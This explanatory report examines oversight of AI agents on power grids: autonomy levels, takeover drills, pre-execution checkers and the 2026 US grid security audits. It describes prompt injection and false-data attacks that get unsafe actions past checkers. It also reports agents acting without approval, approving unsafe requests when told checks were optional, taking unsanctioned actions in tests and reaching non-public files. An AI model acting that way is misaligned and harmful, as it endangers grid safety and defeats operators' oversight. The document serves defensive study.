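| A3, bounded orchestration | Which relaxations it may propose but not execute | Under rare conditions, relaxations that reflect physical importance |
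| A4, bounded loop | A trajectory envelope and a commitment quota | Every step within limits, and no conflicting commitments |
| A5, supervised | All four parts of the authorisation | Records of takeover drills across rare conditions |

At A3, for example, a good agent would give up a cost saving rather than touch a line's limit. The step from A4 to A5 is less clear, since an A4 agent already has all four parts.

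The labels are not standard either. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses A1 to A5 to indicate how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume, and its A3 agents execute multi-step tasks under supervision. A contract that mentions "A3" therefore needs to specify the scale.

The proposal sensibly requires evidence from rare conditions rather than accumulated running hours, but it sets no pass mark, and a demanding one would be hard to meet. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of cases, a utility needs about 300 independent trials without a failure. If the condition occurs twice a year, that takes 150 years. Nearly all the evidence would therefore have to come from simulators, and even a perfect score on the 39 simulated failures in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) would leave a failure rate of up to about 7% possible at the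 same confidence level.

A utility must also revalidate the level whenever the agent's memory or tools change. An agent that learns from every fifteen-minute cycle changes its memory 96 times a day, so in practice the utility would have to freeze the memory between reviews. The proposal does not list a new underlying model as a reason to revalidate, although a new model could change the agent's behaviour more than a new tool would.

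The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a simpler scale in its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. Level 0 involves no AI. At level 1, AI assists people without affecting plant safety or control. At level 2 a person vets and carries out its recommendations, at level 3 it acts under human oversight, and at level 4 it runs without relying on human intervention. The plan calls the levels notional. Higher levels may need more scrutiny, but unlike A-CPES, the plan does not specify the evidence needed to move between them. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which the NRC wrote with the Canadian and British regulators (CNSC and ONR), adds a second scale for how serious a failure would be. A-CPES considers whether errors are irreversible when choosing where the loop closes, but its levels do not distinguish an agent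 that schedules one battery from one that schedules a region. The NRC's scale has not led to new regulations on AI. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists new rulemaking among the options that NRC staff liked least, and in November 2026 the NRC still described its existing framework as generally sufficient.

### Withdrawing the agent

To keep an agent at A4 or A5, a utility must regularly withdraw it and measure whether the staff on duty can take over within the original timescale. Grid companies already hold drills for equipment failures, and this drill treats the agent as the failed equipment. Zhang and colleagues require it because dispatchers can lose their skills while the agent performs well, and the agent's performance figures would not show that loss.

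Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are when they have to step in, which she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents and warns that some users may never acquire the necessary skills. This could happen to a dispatcher hired after the agent was deployed.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how the decline can happen even if managers foresee it. In its model, an organisation uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. With the weakest checker, the organisation finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. With the best checker, it finds 99.3% but stops paying for routine practice, and detection drops to 21.5% when the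 checker fails. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements. Empirical evidence is more limited. In one study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into use, though the study could not separate loss of skill from other causes.

Occasional drills can measure skill but probably cannot maintain it. According to Gan and Gan, US rules require nuclear reactor operators to take an operating test every year and to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. A grid company could likewise make each dispatcher work some shifts without the agent. It would need a simulator for rare conditions, since withdrawing the agent during a real emergency would be reckless.

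A-CPES does not specify what happens if the staff fail. If the utility responds by lowering the agent's level, it gives more work to people who have just shown that they cannot do it. Retraining them takes time. Gan and Gan calculate that if training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their capability each period, an organisation must start with 37% more capability than it needs. The utility therefore has to set its pass mark well above the minimum it needs.

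### Whether the loop must be handed over whole

Zhang and colleagues argue in A-CPES that a utility must hand over all seven segments to the agent, and conclude that "incomplete agentic is ineffective agentic". They say that without context the agent is only a script that calls a solver, without execution it stops at a plan, and without memory it starts from zero in each cycle.

Their arguments show that an agent is less useful with a segment missing, but not that it is worthless. They call the seven segments pairwise preconditions, but give one short argument per segment rather than one for each of the 21 pairs. CAISO's agents also count against the claim, since they appear to save analysts a good deal of work without executing anything on the grid. Leaving out a segment can also remove a danger. An agent without long-term memory cannot build up unapproved habits, and one that cannot delegate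 cannot promise the same battery twice through its delegates.

The claim also conflicts with official advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from a group of allied cyber-security agencies, recommends starting with low-risk tasks and deploying agents incrementally. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC see advantages in dividing an AI system into independent modules, because engineers can isolate faults and trace their causes more easily.

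The autonomy levels resolve part of this conflict. In A-CPES, all seven segments run in every mode, and higher levels let the agent do more without a person. A utility could start at A1 and move up over several years. But the levels make the claim easier to defend only by weakening it. At A3, the agent may propose a relaxed problem but not execute it, so a person still controls the step that affects the grid. If that counts as handing over the whole loop, "whole" means only that the agent drafts every kind of work, which a cautious regulator could accept.

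The levels leave open whether one agent may have different levels for different tasks. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes granting autonomy skill by skill, with each promotion requiring evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation. If quality drops, the system demotes the skill automatically. An agent could then adjust voltage within set limits while a person still approved every switching order. This seems safer for a control room, because after a mistake the utility could withdraw one permission without handing the entire job back to its dispatchers.

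## Tests of software that checks an agent's action before it runs

The veto that A-CPES places outside the agent is only a proposal, but engineers have built simpler checks. Software placed between an AI system and the equipment examines each action before it takes effect. Google was using such checks on data-centre cooling by 2018, and three experiments from 2026 test them on simulated power grids.

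### Google's cooling system

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling. Operators vetted the recommendations and entered them by hand. They learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found this work too laborious and asked whether they could get similar savings without it. By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly in several data centres, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

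Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. The system discarded actions that had uncertain effects or broke safety limits written by the operators, then sent the remaining action with the lowest expected energy use to the data centre. The local control system checked that action against its own limits before carrying it out. An error in the cloud software could therefore push the cooling past the local limits only if the local check also failed.

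Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules on site then took over smoothly. If continuous monitoring found a breach of the safety limits, the system automatically switched to a neutral state.

Cooling efficiency was 12% better than its historical level when direct control began, and about 30% better nine months later. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. These are the company's own figures, and a comparison with past performance can't fully separate the AI's effect from other changes at the sites. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local system rejected an action, which would have been the best evidence of what the second check contributed.

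DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, which makes building controls, to test a similar system in two commercial facilities. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of about 9% and 13% compared with Trane's rule-based controller. This is stronger evidence than the 2018 figures because the two controllers took turns, often on alternate days. The system could guarantee limits on the settings it chose, but limits on the results, such as later temperature readings, held only if its prediction model was right.

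*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the Trane work as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Jim Gao, who led DeepMind's energy team, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI for running data centres. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists the company's 2026 announcements, which include a liquid-cooling project and an assistant that advises operators.

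### How a check works on a grid

The cooling system chose from a fixed set of controls in one building. On a grid, opening one line changes the flow on many others, so a list of permitted settings is not enough and the checking software has to simulate the result. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a prototype that does this in four steps:

1. The agent proposes one command in a fixed format, such as opening line A. The software rejects unknown commands, missing fields and impossible values.
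2. The software applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and runs a power-flow calculation.
3. It compares the result with the limits. The network must stay in one piece, lines and generators must stay within their ratings, and any disconnection of customers must stay within a set amount.
4. If every limit holds, the software releases the command. Otherwise it blocks the command and refers it, with a list of the broken limits, to a person or a separately certified controller.

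The agent has no password or other access to the equipment, so it cannot go around the check.

Suppose a city draws 240 megawatts over three identical lines, 80 on each, and each line can carry 100. A work order mentions a fault code on line A, and the agent proposes opening (disconnecting) that line. The software simulates the action and blocks it, showing the dispatcher that lines B and C would each carry 120 megawatts, 20 over their limit. At night, when the city draws only 180 megawatts, opening line A would put 90 on each of the other two, so the software would allow the command.

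The release may still be a mistake. With line A open, losing line B would put all 180 megawatts on line C, so the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule. TwinGridShield would not detect this because it checks only the state directly after the action, and Rafy leaves contingency analysis to future work.

### When the checker's model is wrong

Rafy ran 1,000 trials on a standard test network with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. Half of the trials simulated prompt injection. A random source, rather than a language model, proposed the actions, and Rafy set it to pick an unsafe action 84% of the time during the simulated attacks.

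The agent picked an unsafe command in 421 of the 500 attacked trials. Checking only the format of the commands stopped none of them, since an unsafe command can be correctly formatted. A filter that searched the text for signs of an attack let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through, blocked no safe actions, and nearly always took less than half a millisecond.

The zero is weak evidence of safety, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same model of the grid both defined which actions were unsafe and checked them. A second test is more useful because the checker's model differed from the simulated grid. When demand at each node differed from the measurements by up to 20%, the checker approved 5.6% of the unsafe actions. When every line could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it approved 30.1%. Even a 5% error in the line limits led it to approve 10.2%. Errors in demand partly cancel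 out across a network, but when all the limits are too high, every error makes the checker more likely to approve an unsafe action.

In the city example, if the lines' true limit were 80 megawatts instead of 100, the night-time command would overload both remaining lines. The utility could guard against this by setting the software's limit to 85. But if the lines can really carry 100, the software would then refuse a safe command.

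The exact percentages would differ on another grid, since Rafy had to make up the line limits. The calculation also ignores voltage and reactive power.

### When the agent and the checker share false data

Even a perfect model gives wrong answers if the measurements it uses are false. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) points out that checks of this kind usually read the same data as the agent. The same false measurement can then lead the agent to propose an unsafe action and the check to pass it, so their agreement is not evidence that the action is safe. Official guidance describes having several agents approve an action, and the same objection applies there if they all rely on the same data.

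Xia simulated a local network with 123 nodes and 26 solar plants. Solar plants raise the voltage around them, so the network company caps their output. Each case is a request from a group of two to five plants to relax their cap. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere above 105% of normal in a hidden simulation of the "true" grid, which is separate from the company's model. All 1,654 requests would bring the voltage close to the limit, which makes the test harder than everyday operation.

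The simulated attacker controls the measurements that the solar plants report and makes the voltage look lower than it is. Standard tests for bad data rarely detect this. Xia proposes reading up to four smart meters that the attacker does not control, at the places where the model predicts the largest voltage rise. The software adds the predicted rise to each reading and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit.

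For example, suppose the false data put the voltage at 102.5% of normal, and the model predicts that the request will add 1.5 points. The ordinary check adds the two, gets 104% and approves the request. But a customer's meter shows 104.2%, which would rise to 105.7%, so Xia's check refuses it. If the meter readings give no reason to refuse, the software first carries out a quarter or half of the request and checks that the voltage changes as predicted.

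| Check | Unsafe requests approved, with false data | Safe requests refused, with true data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary check that also asks the solar plants for new readings | 94% | 3% |
| Ordinary check with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary check with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters and a partial trial | 3% | 22% |

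Safety margins do badly here because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. How the software uses the independent readings also matters. Xia tried adding them to the company's overall estimate of the voltages, which also used the false data. With both methods tuned to refuse a similar share of safe requests, the combined estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, while comparing the independent readings directly with the limit approved 8%.

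The 3% in the table is for an attacker who had not prepared for this check. Xia then designed attacks against it and found that it was weak because the predicted rise still depended partly on what the solar plants reported. After Xia corrected this, attacks aimed at the check got 20% of unsafe requests approved. The improved check also approved 12% of unsafe requests when a mistake in the company's records placed a solar plant on the wrong one of the network's three phases. The meters could not fully correct the error because the company used the same records to tell which phase each meter was on.

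Xia also let three of Anthropic's Claude models handle requests without an outside check. They usually compared the false data with the meters unprompted, although he had expected it to mislead them as it had misled the ordinary check. None approved an unsafe request in full. But when Xia added a note saying that verification was not required, two of the models approved a total of three unsafe requests, all of which the outside check would have blocked.

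In a further test, two of the models could call the check as a tool. They used it in 93% to 100% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce the number of violations, because nearly all the remaining violations were errors by the check itself. However, a simple script that never called the check caused 72 violations when checking was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although it then completed no work. A utility cannot be sure that its next model will use the check as often as these two did, so it should make the check compulsory. In Xia's test, doing so reduced the share of safe output that the models released by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

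### Approval in a simulated control room

Some actions need a person's permission even when they break no physical limit. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested software that enforces this. Their assistant answers operators' questions using a model of the Greek transmission network and real measurements. The language model chooses which tools to use, and a separate layer of software enforces four rules:

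- The assistant may use only nine approved tools.
- It may take at most five steps per request.
- An operator must approve any action with side effects.
- Every number in the results must come from the calculation software or the request itself, not from the language model.

The team gave the assistant 118 tasks, including attempts to trick it, and ran each task five times. It completed 93.7% of the 590 runs and broke no rules in any of them. The rules also held in all 1,416 runs of a comparison between four language models, and enforcing them took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. Without the layer, the main model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it, and the calculations supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers. The result for numbers is more informative than the result for approvals, which was almost inevitable because the layer was also the part that asked for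 approval.

This is good evidence that software can enforce such rules whichever model is behind it, but weaker evidence about control rooms. The actions that needed approval were a simulation of line failures and two forecasts, none of which changes the grid, and a test program approved the proposals automatically in place of an operator. In three runs the model proposed simulating the failure of one line when the task asked for two, and the approval rule still counted as satisfied, because it requires only that somebody approve an action, not that they notice what is wrong with it.

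The rule on numbers has a similar gap. In five runs the model used the wrong data series, such as forecast generation instead of forecast demand, so the numbers were genuine but did not answer the question. Each answer included its source, so an attentive operator could have spotted the error. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether operators notice such errors.

### How reliable the agents are

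Checks before execution cannot help when an agent overlooks a danger and proposes no action. PowerAgentBench, a pair of test collections from June 2026, gives some idea of how often this happens.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could find the most dangerous double failures on a simulated network with 39 nodes. The network's 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 pairs, and an agent could simulate only 80 of them before naming the 20 worst. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, the best result of the four language models. A simple rule, which simulates the pairs that already carry the most power, found 52%. The agents had a tool that ranked the pairs this way, so GPT-5.5 would have done better by following that ranking. The agents could also adjust power stations to reduce the danger, but none of the language models tried.

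Agents did much better on narrower tasks in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026). One task was to repair a computer model of a solar plant that failed all eight of its quality tests. The agent could change only four control settings and had five attempts. Two Claude models succeeded in all ten runs, and a smaller one succeeded in nine.

In the other task, the agent had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test remedies. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in every run, two Claude models in 90% and a smaller Claude model in 70%. A small open model from Alibaba never succeeded. Most failures by the two weakest models came from trouble operating the simulation software, not from misjudging the short circuits.

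Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence, and all ten runs used the same case. *PowerBench* (2026) found a similar difference between narrow and broad tasks in September, with leading models doing reasonably well on single devices but struggling to analyse several together. Newer models may well have improved on the June results. For now, an agent seems better suited to a well-defined repair than to an open search for possible problems, which a utility should still leave to conventional screening software.

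Programs that check agents' work can contain errors. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) presents 41 groups of tasks and a program that recalculates the engineering result of each answer. Trashchenkov treated tasks that every agent failed as a possible sign of a faulty test, and the trial runs exposed a bug in the program that its own consistency checks had missed. A utility could similarly have engineers review any type of action that its checking software always refuses, to see whether the software is wrong.

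### After a refusal

Each refusal gives a person more work. If a network company received 100 safe requests close to the voltage limit in a day, Xia's check would wrongly refuse about 22 of them. It almost never refuses those further from the limit, so staff would probably have the most extra work on sunny days, when many solar plants want to export at once. Staff who see many needless refusals may start overriding them out of habit. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists inadequate human oversight among the gaps that recur in all four fields it surveys, including power systems.

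Refusing an action is also safe only if the grid is safe without it. TwinGridShield releases a command only if every limit holds afterwards. Suppose a line carries 130 megawatts against a limit of 100, and the best single action would bring it down to 105. The software would refuse that action because the line would still be over its limit, and the line would stay at 130 until a person intervened. For emergencies, a check would also need to release actions that reduce an overload without creating a new problem elsewhere.

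Google's cooling system had a better fallback, because it switched to conventional rules whenever AI control ended. A utility could do the same for an overloaded line by installing a fixed controller that cuts generation if no dispatcher responds within a few minutes. That controller would work even if the agent and its checker had both failed.

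## The 2026 US grid security audits and access for AI tools

A program that checks an agent's commands protects the grid only if the agent has no other way to reach the equipment. In North America, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards already govern access to control systems. In October 2026, federal auditors reported on how companies apply these standards to AI tools.

### The CIP standards and who audits them

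NERC writes the CIP standards, which become binding in the United States once FERC approves them. A violation can cost a company more than a million dollars a day. The standards protect the bulk electric system, which broadly means equipment running at 100 kilovolts or more. They would probably not cover an American version of the Xinchang agent, which switches 10- and 35-kilovolt lines.

Under CIP-002, each company lists the computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes and rates them as high, medium or low impact. An agent that can open a breaker on a major line would normally meet the 15-minute test, but one that suggests maintenance dates for next month probably would not.

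High- and medium-impact systems must meet detailed requirements on access, logging and changes, while low-impact systems need only a few basic protections. FERC warns that a company that rates a system too low may therefore leave out controls that the risk calls for (quoted in Beard, 2025, *FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance*).

NERC's regional bodies do most of the auditing. FERC has also led some audits every year since fiscal 2016, according to its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* describes how FERC staff request data, visit sites, interview employees at several levels and watch how the equipment operates. The staff then publish the lessons without naming the companies.

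### What FERC staff found in 2026

The latest report came out on 13 October 2026 and covers audits of several companies in the year to 30 September. Most of what these companies did met the standards, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. FERC staff drew three lessons from the rest.

The first lesson concerns new solar, wind and battery plants whose owners had not rated their computer systems and, in some cases, had not registered with NERC. Several owners were waiting until every phase of construction was complete. One plant ran commercially above the size threshold for more than a year before its owner registered. The other two lessons deal with shared control centres and AI tools.

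FERC uses the term "super intelligence" for AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which are general-purpose assistants rather than agents built to run a grid. Staff found that companies increasingly had such tools inside networks covered by the CIP standards. The companies generally kept the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. These few anonymous audits show that AI tools have reached such networks, but not how common this is across the industry.

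Staff linked the finding to three requirements of standard CIP-004-7. R4 covers granting and reviewing access to control systems, R5 covers revoking that access, and R6 covers sensitive information about the systems, such as network diagrams that would help an attacker.

| Step | Control systems (R4 and R5) | Sensitive information (R6) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Authorise access according to need | Authorise according to need before providing access |
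| Review | Each calendar quarter, check that everyone with access has an authorisation record. Every 15 calendar months, check that each account's privileges are correct and necessary | Every 15 calendar months, check that everyone with access has an authorisation record and still needs the access |
| Revoke when somebody leaves | Remove remote access and unescorted physical access within 24 hours. For high-impact systems, close remaining personal accounts and change shared passwords within 30 days | Remove access by the end of the next calendar day |
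| Revoke when somebody changes jobs | Remove access by the end of the day after the company decides that the person no longer needs it | No separate deadline |

These requirements apply to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach. FERC staff also suggested measures under four other standards, which cover network boundaries and remote access (CIP-005), system security (CIP-007), information protection (CIP-011) and suppliers (CIP-013). The suggestions are voluntary, and the report creates no new standard.

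### Access rules written for people

CIP-004-7 fits AI tools awkwardly because its drafters had employees and contractors in mind. Its deadlines for revoking access start when a person leaves or moves to another job. Neither event applies to an AI tool, so a company has to decide for itself which events should start the deadlines. The end of the supplier's contract is an obvious one, and the replacement of the underlying model is probably another.

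An AI tool may also work through an employee's account. Suppose an engineer can open 4,000 documents, including diagrams of the control centre's network, and her AI assistant can use any of them to answer questions. The access list contains her name and a valid authorisation, so it passes every review. But whoever authorised her access did not consider that an assistant could search all the documents in moments, or that a prompt injection hidden in an email might lead it to put a diagram's contents into a reply.

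If she pastes a diagram into a public chatbot, the information leaves the company. Under R6, access means being able to both obtain and use information, so the company would need to know whether the supplier's staff can read the diagram.

Giving each tool its own account solves part of the problem. The company can then limit the tool's permissions without limiting the engineer's, trace what the tool did and shut it off separately. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* recommends that companies ask where an agent can inherit a user's privileges, which an ordinary list of authorised people does not show.

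### Shared control centres

The auditors found two arrangements in which several generator operators, the companies responsible for running power plants, relied on one control centre. In each, an unregistered parent company or a shared contractor monitored and controlled the plants. Each operator rated its own systems low impact, although the combined generation met the criteria for medium impact. None had a rating process that took the combined generation into account.

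Under CIP-002, a generator operator's control centre is at least medium impact if it controls 1,500 megawatts or more within one interconnected grid. Suppose four operators each own 450 megawatts of wind and solar plants in Texas and hire the same contractor to run them. Each operator counts only its own 450 megawatts and chooses the low rating, even though the contractor can shut down all 1,800 megawatts.

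The mistake removes most of the protection, because requirements R4 to R6 of CIP-004-7 don't apply to low-impact systems. If the contractor gave an AI tool access to its controls, those requirements wouldn't have obliged any of the four operators to authorise or review that access. The contractor might have no direct duty either, since the CIP standards bind registered companies. FERC staff cite Order No. 693 on responsibility for delegated tasks.

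Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out that FERC did not attribute these wrong ratings to AI. But an agent that serves many sites could quickly recreate the problem. A supplier might sell the same agent to forty plant owners, each of whom approves it for a single small plant. A faulty update would then reach all forty plants at once, and a prompt injection might too if the agent read the same poisoned document at every site.

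Counting the total in each control centre would help only if somebody recognised the agent as part of one. NERC has long defined a control centre as a facility with operating staff, together with its data centres, and a supplier's servers may not fit that description. The definition also misses separate copies of the same model at different sites. Forty copies with no shared controls can still make the same mistake on the same hot afternoon. Planners could address both cases by studying what happens if every plant using the agent disconnects at once, much as they study the mistaken operation of a remedial action scheme.

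Regulators are paying more attention to small systems that together pose a large risk. The 2025 audits also covered control-centre ratings, and FERC staff advised companies to take distributed energy resources into account in them, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's 2027 monitoring plan lists aggregated control as one of its security risks.

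A March 2026 rule from FERC (2026) also addressed coordinated attacks through many low-impact systems. The new version of the standard, CIP-003-11, adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. These controls are useful against intruders, but they would probably do little about a supplier's agent that logs in correctly and sends a bad command, since the agent is a legitimate user.

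### When a supplier changes the model

For high- and medium-impact systems, CIP-010-4 requires a company to keep a baseline, which is a record of how each system is set up. It contains five items:

- the operating system or firmware
- commercial and open-source software, with versions
- custom software
- open network ports
- security patches

Before making a change that departs from the baseline, the company must authorise it and work out which security controls it could affect. Afterwards it must check that those controls still work and update the record within 30 days. For high-impact systems, it must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

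A supplier can change a model without altering any of the five items. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the software in the control room keeps the same version, ports and patches while its answers change. Ampyx Cyber identifies this gap in CIP-010-4 and adds that suppliers switch on features in products that a utility approved years ago. Either change can bypass the utility's process because nobody at the utility asked for it.

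A transmission company might install an AI assistant to recommend line limits. Lines can carry more power in cool weather, so the assistant would use the forecast to propose a limit for each hour. A dispatcher would check each limit and type it into the control system.

1. **March 2026.** The company authorises an account that can only read measurements and existing limits. It checks the account's privileges on the same day.
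2. **June 2026.** The supplier adds a feature that enters limits directly. It needs permission to write to the control system, and an administrator grants this on a routine settings screen. The installed software is unchanged, so the next baseline check finds nothing.
3. **July 2026.** The quarterly review confirms that the account has an authorisation record. It does, from March.
4. **August 2026.** On a hot afternoon the assistant uses an outdated forecast and raises a line's limit from 100 megawatts to 110. The line carries 104. No alarm sounds, because the alarm now uses the new limit.
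5. **June 2027.** The next full check of privileges falls due and would reveal the write permission.

The company arguably broke requirement R4 of CIP-004-7 in June 2026, when the administrator widened the account's access without proper authorisation. Under the standard's timetable, the mistake could remain in place for a year. The update also defeated the safeguard of keeping official limits where the agent cannot change them.

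The consultancy Ampyx Cyber lists changes that should reopen an approval, including new permissions, new data connections, a new model version and the removal of a point where a person approves an action. For each change, the company would keep evidence, such as a comparison of the permissions before and after. The list is a starting point and is not binding, but a review triggered by the new permission would have caught this problem in June 2026.

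The company could avoid reviewing every new model version by requiring a fixed version in its contract, or by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines and deciding when to replace it. It could also send the assistant a one-way copy of the control system's data instead of giving it an account on the live system. No software update could then give the assistant write access, although a new model could still give worse recommendations.

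### What an audit of access cannot show

Suppose the company had a genuine need for the assistant to enter line limits, gave it the correct permissions and completed every review on time. The assistant could still use the outdated forecast and set the limit at 110 megawatts. An auditor checking R4 to R6 would find no violation, because those requirements cover whether the assistant was allowed to change the limit, not whether the new limit was sensible.

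The security logs would not settle it either. CIP-007 requires companies to log events such as successful and failed logins and detected malicious code. Such a log could show that the assistant's account connected at 14:05, but not which forecast it had read or why it chose 110. An investigator would need fuller records, like those A-CPES proposes. Ampyx Cyber advises companies to check whether they record prompts and tool calls well enough to reconstruct an incident.

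Authorisation records can also understate what an agent can do. Ampyx Cyber cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These tests measured hacking ability, so the rate is weak evidence about an assistant that recommends line limits. But the results do suggest that a company should test whether its barriers stop an agent, instead of relying on the list of permissions.

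The auditors were checking security, so none of this is a criticism of them. Judging the tools' decisions would take something closer to the analysis that PRC-012-2 requires after each operation of a remedial action scheme. American grid companies have no equivalent rule for AI tools, only voluntary advice.

### New York's reporting requirement

On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to make two filings about AI by 16 November. According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, each utility must list all its uses of AI in the first filing, with each system's purpose and level of human oversight. In the second, it must disclose its policies, including how it verifies AI systems, tests them before deployment, allows staff to override them and protects personal data.

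The order is broader than the CIP standards in some respects. It covers gas and water, and it has no 100-kilovolt threshold, so a utility must report an agent on a local distribution network. It also covers tools that only give advice.

The regulator's chair, Rory Christian, said at the session adopting the order that utilities would file the twice-yearly reports, but the order sets a deadline only for the two November filings. Dennis Dibari, who presented the order for the regulator's staff, called it "step zero" and planned to propose that utilities update their lists as new uses emerge. Arizona opened an inquiry in March 2026 but has not ordered an inventory.

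The contents specified for New York's filings do not include notice of updates to a listed system, the permissions each system holds or the errors it has made. Dibari's proposal would not necessarily require notice of updates either, because a new permission for an existing tool may not count as a new use.

The regulator will also learn only what the utilities know. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website during an internal test. By its own account, OpenAI did not notice for about eight weeks, even though it ran both the agent and the test. A utility that rents an agent from a supplier will usually see less of the agent's activity than OpenAI could.

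A filing about the line-limit assistant in May 2026 would have stated correctly that a dispatcher entered every limit. By the end of June, dispatchers no longer entered all of them. Reports every six months would reveal the change sooner than a 15-month review of privileges, but only if somebody at the utility had noticed it.

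## What the allied cyber-security agencies advise

The CIP standards cover who may have access to a control system, but they give a utility little help with designing or supervising an AI agent. Government cyber-security agencies have published advice on both. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies from seven countries, including Germany and the UK. It covers AI connected to the systems that run physical equipment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from six of the same nine agencies, covers agents in IT environments. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May 2026.

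### Where the agencies place AI

The Purdue model sorts a company's computers into levels, from the equipment up to the business offices. When a power line carries 104 megawatts against a limit of 100, a sensor in the substation measures the flow at level 0, and a local controller at level 1 passes the reading to the operator's SCADA screen at level 2. Systems at level 3 store it with readings from the whole site, and an analyst in the office may use it in a report at level 4 or 5. A command to open a breaker travels down the levels to the equipment. Barriers between the levels, especially between levels 3 and 4, make it hard for someone who has broken into the office email to send that command.

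| Level | What it contains | How companies use AI there, or might |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that move equipment | As a source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and archives of measurements | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
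| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents, sometimes working on exported data |

These are examples of typical and possible uses, not rules about which uses belong at each level. Some agents already work closer to the equipment than the table suggests, such as the one in Xinchang that stops hydropower units. An agent's level can also be a poor guide to what it can control, because an agent on an office server with a SCADA login can open a breaker as easily as one in the control room.

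The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can invent plausible information. Safety here means preventing physical harm, so a language model should not decide whether a power line is dead before a repair crew touches it, though it could suggest a cheaper schedule for the power stations.

### Data out, but no standing way in

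The agencies prefer a design in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system. A computer inside the network sends a copy of selected measurements to a separate server, and the AI reads them there. The AI has no login to the control network, so an attacker who takes over the AI can read the copied measurements but can't use it to reach the breakers.

The drawbacks are that the copies may be a few minutes old when the AI reads them, and that the AI can only give advice, because somebody else has to carry the result back. An agent that acts needs a separate path into the network. The agencies want companies to approve any such path and route it through the protected zone they already use for remote access.

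They also advise companies to limit, but not ban, active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them and because AI may be too slow for the strict timing of some control systems. A company can put an AI's recommendations through its existing process for approving changes. Where AI alters the control logic, the agencies suggest adding points at which a person steps in, for example when an alternative sensor gives a different reading. Xia's simulated attacks showed the value of having a separate source of readings.

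Companies should also set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, such as a minimum level of performance. The agencies give no numbers, and choosing them is difficult because a tool's accuracy can vary with the time of day. One of ERCOT's forecasting tools, for example, was far less accurate in the early evening than on average. A utility that switched off such a tool whenever its error passed a fixed limit might lose it on most evenings, when spare capacity is scarce. Switching it off might still be right if the older forecast is more accurate at that hour, so the utility should compare the two before it picks a threshold. It also has to keep the older system running and its staff able to use it.

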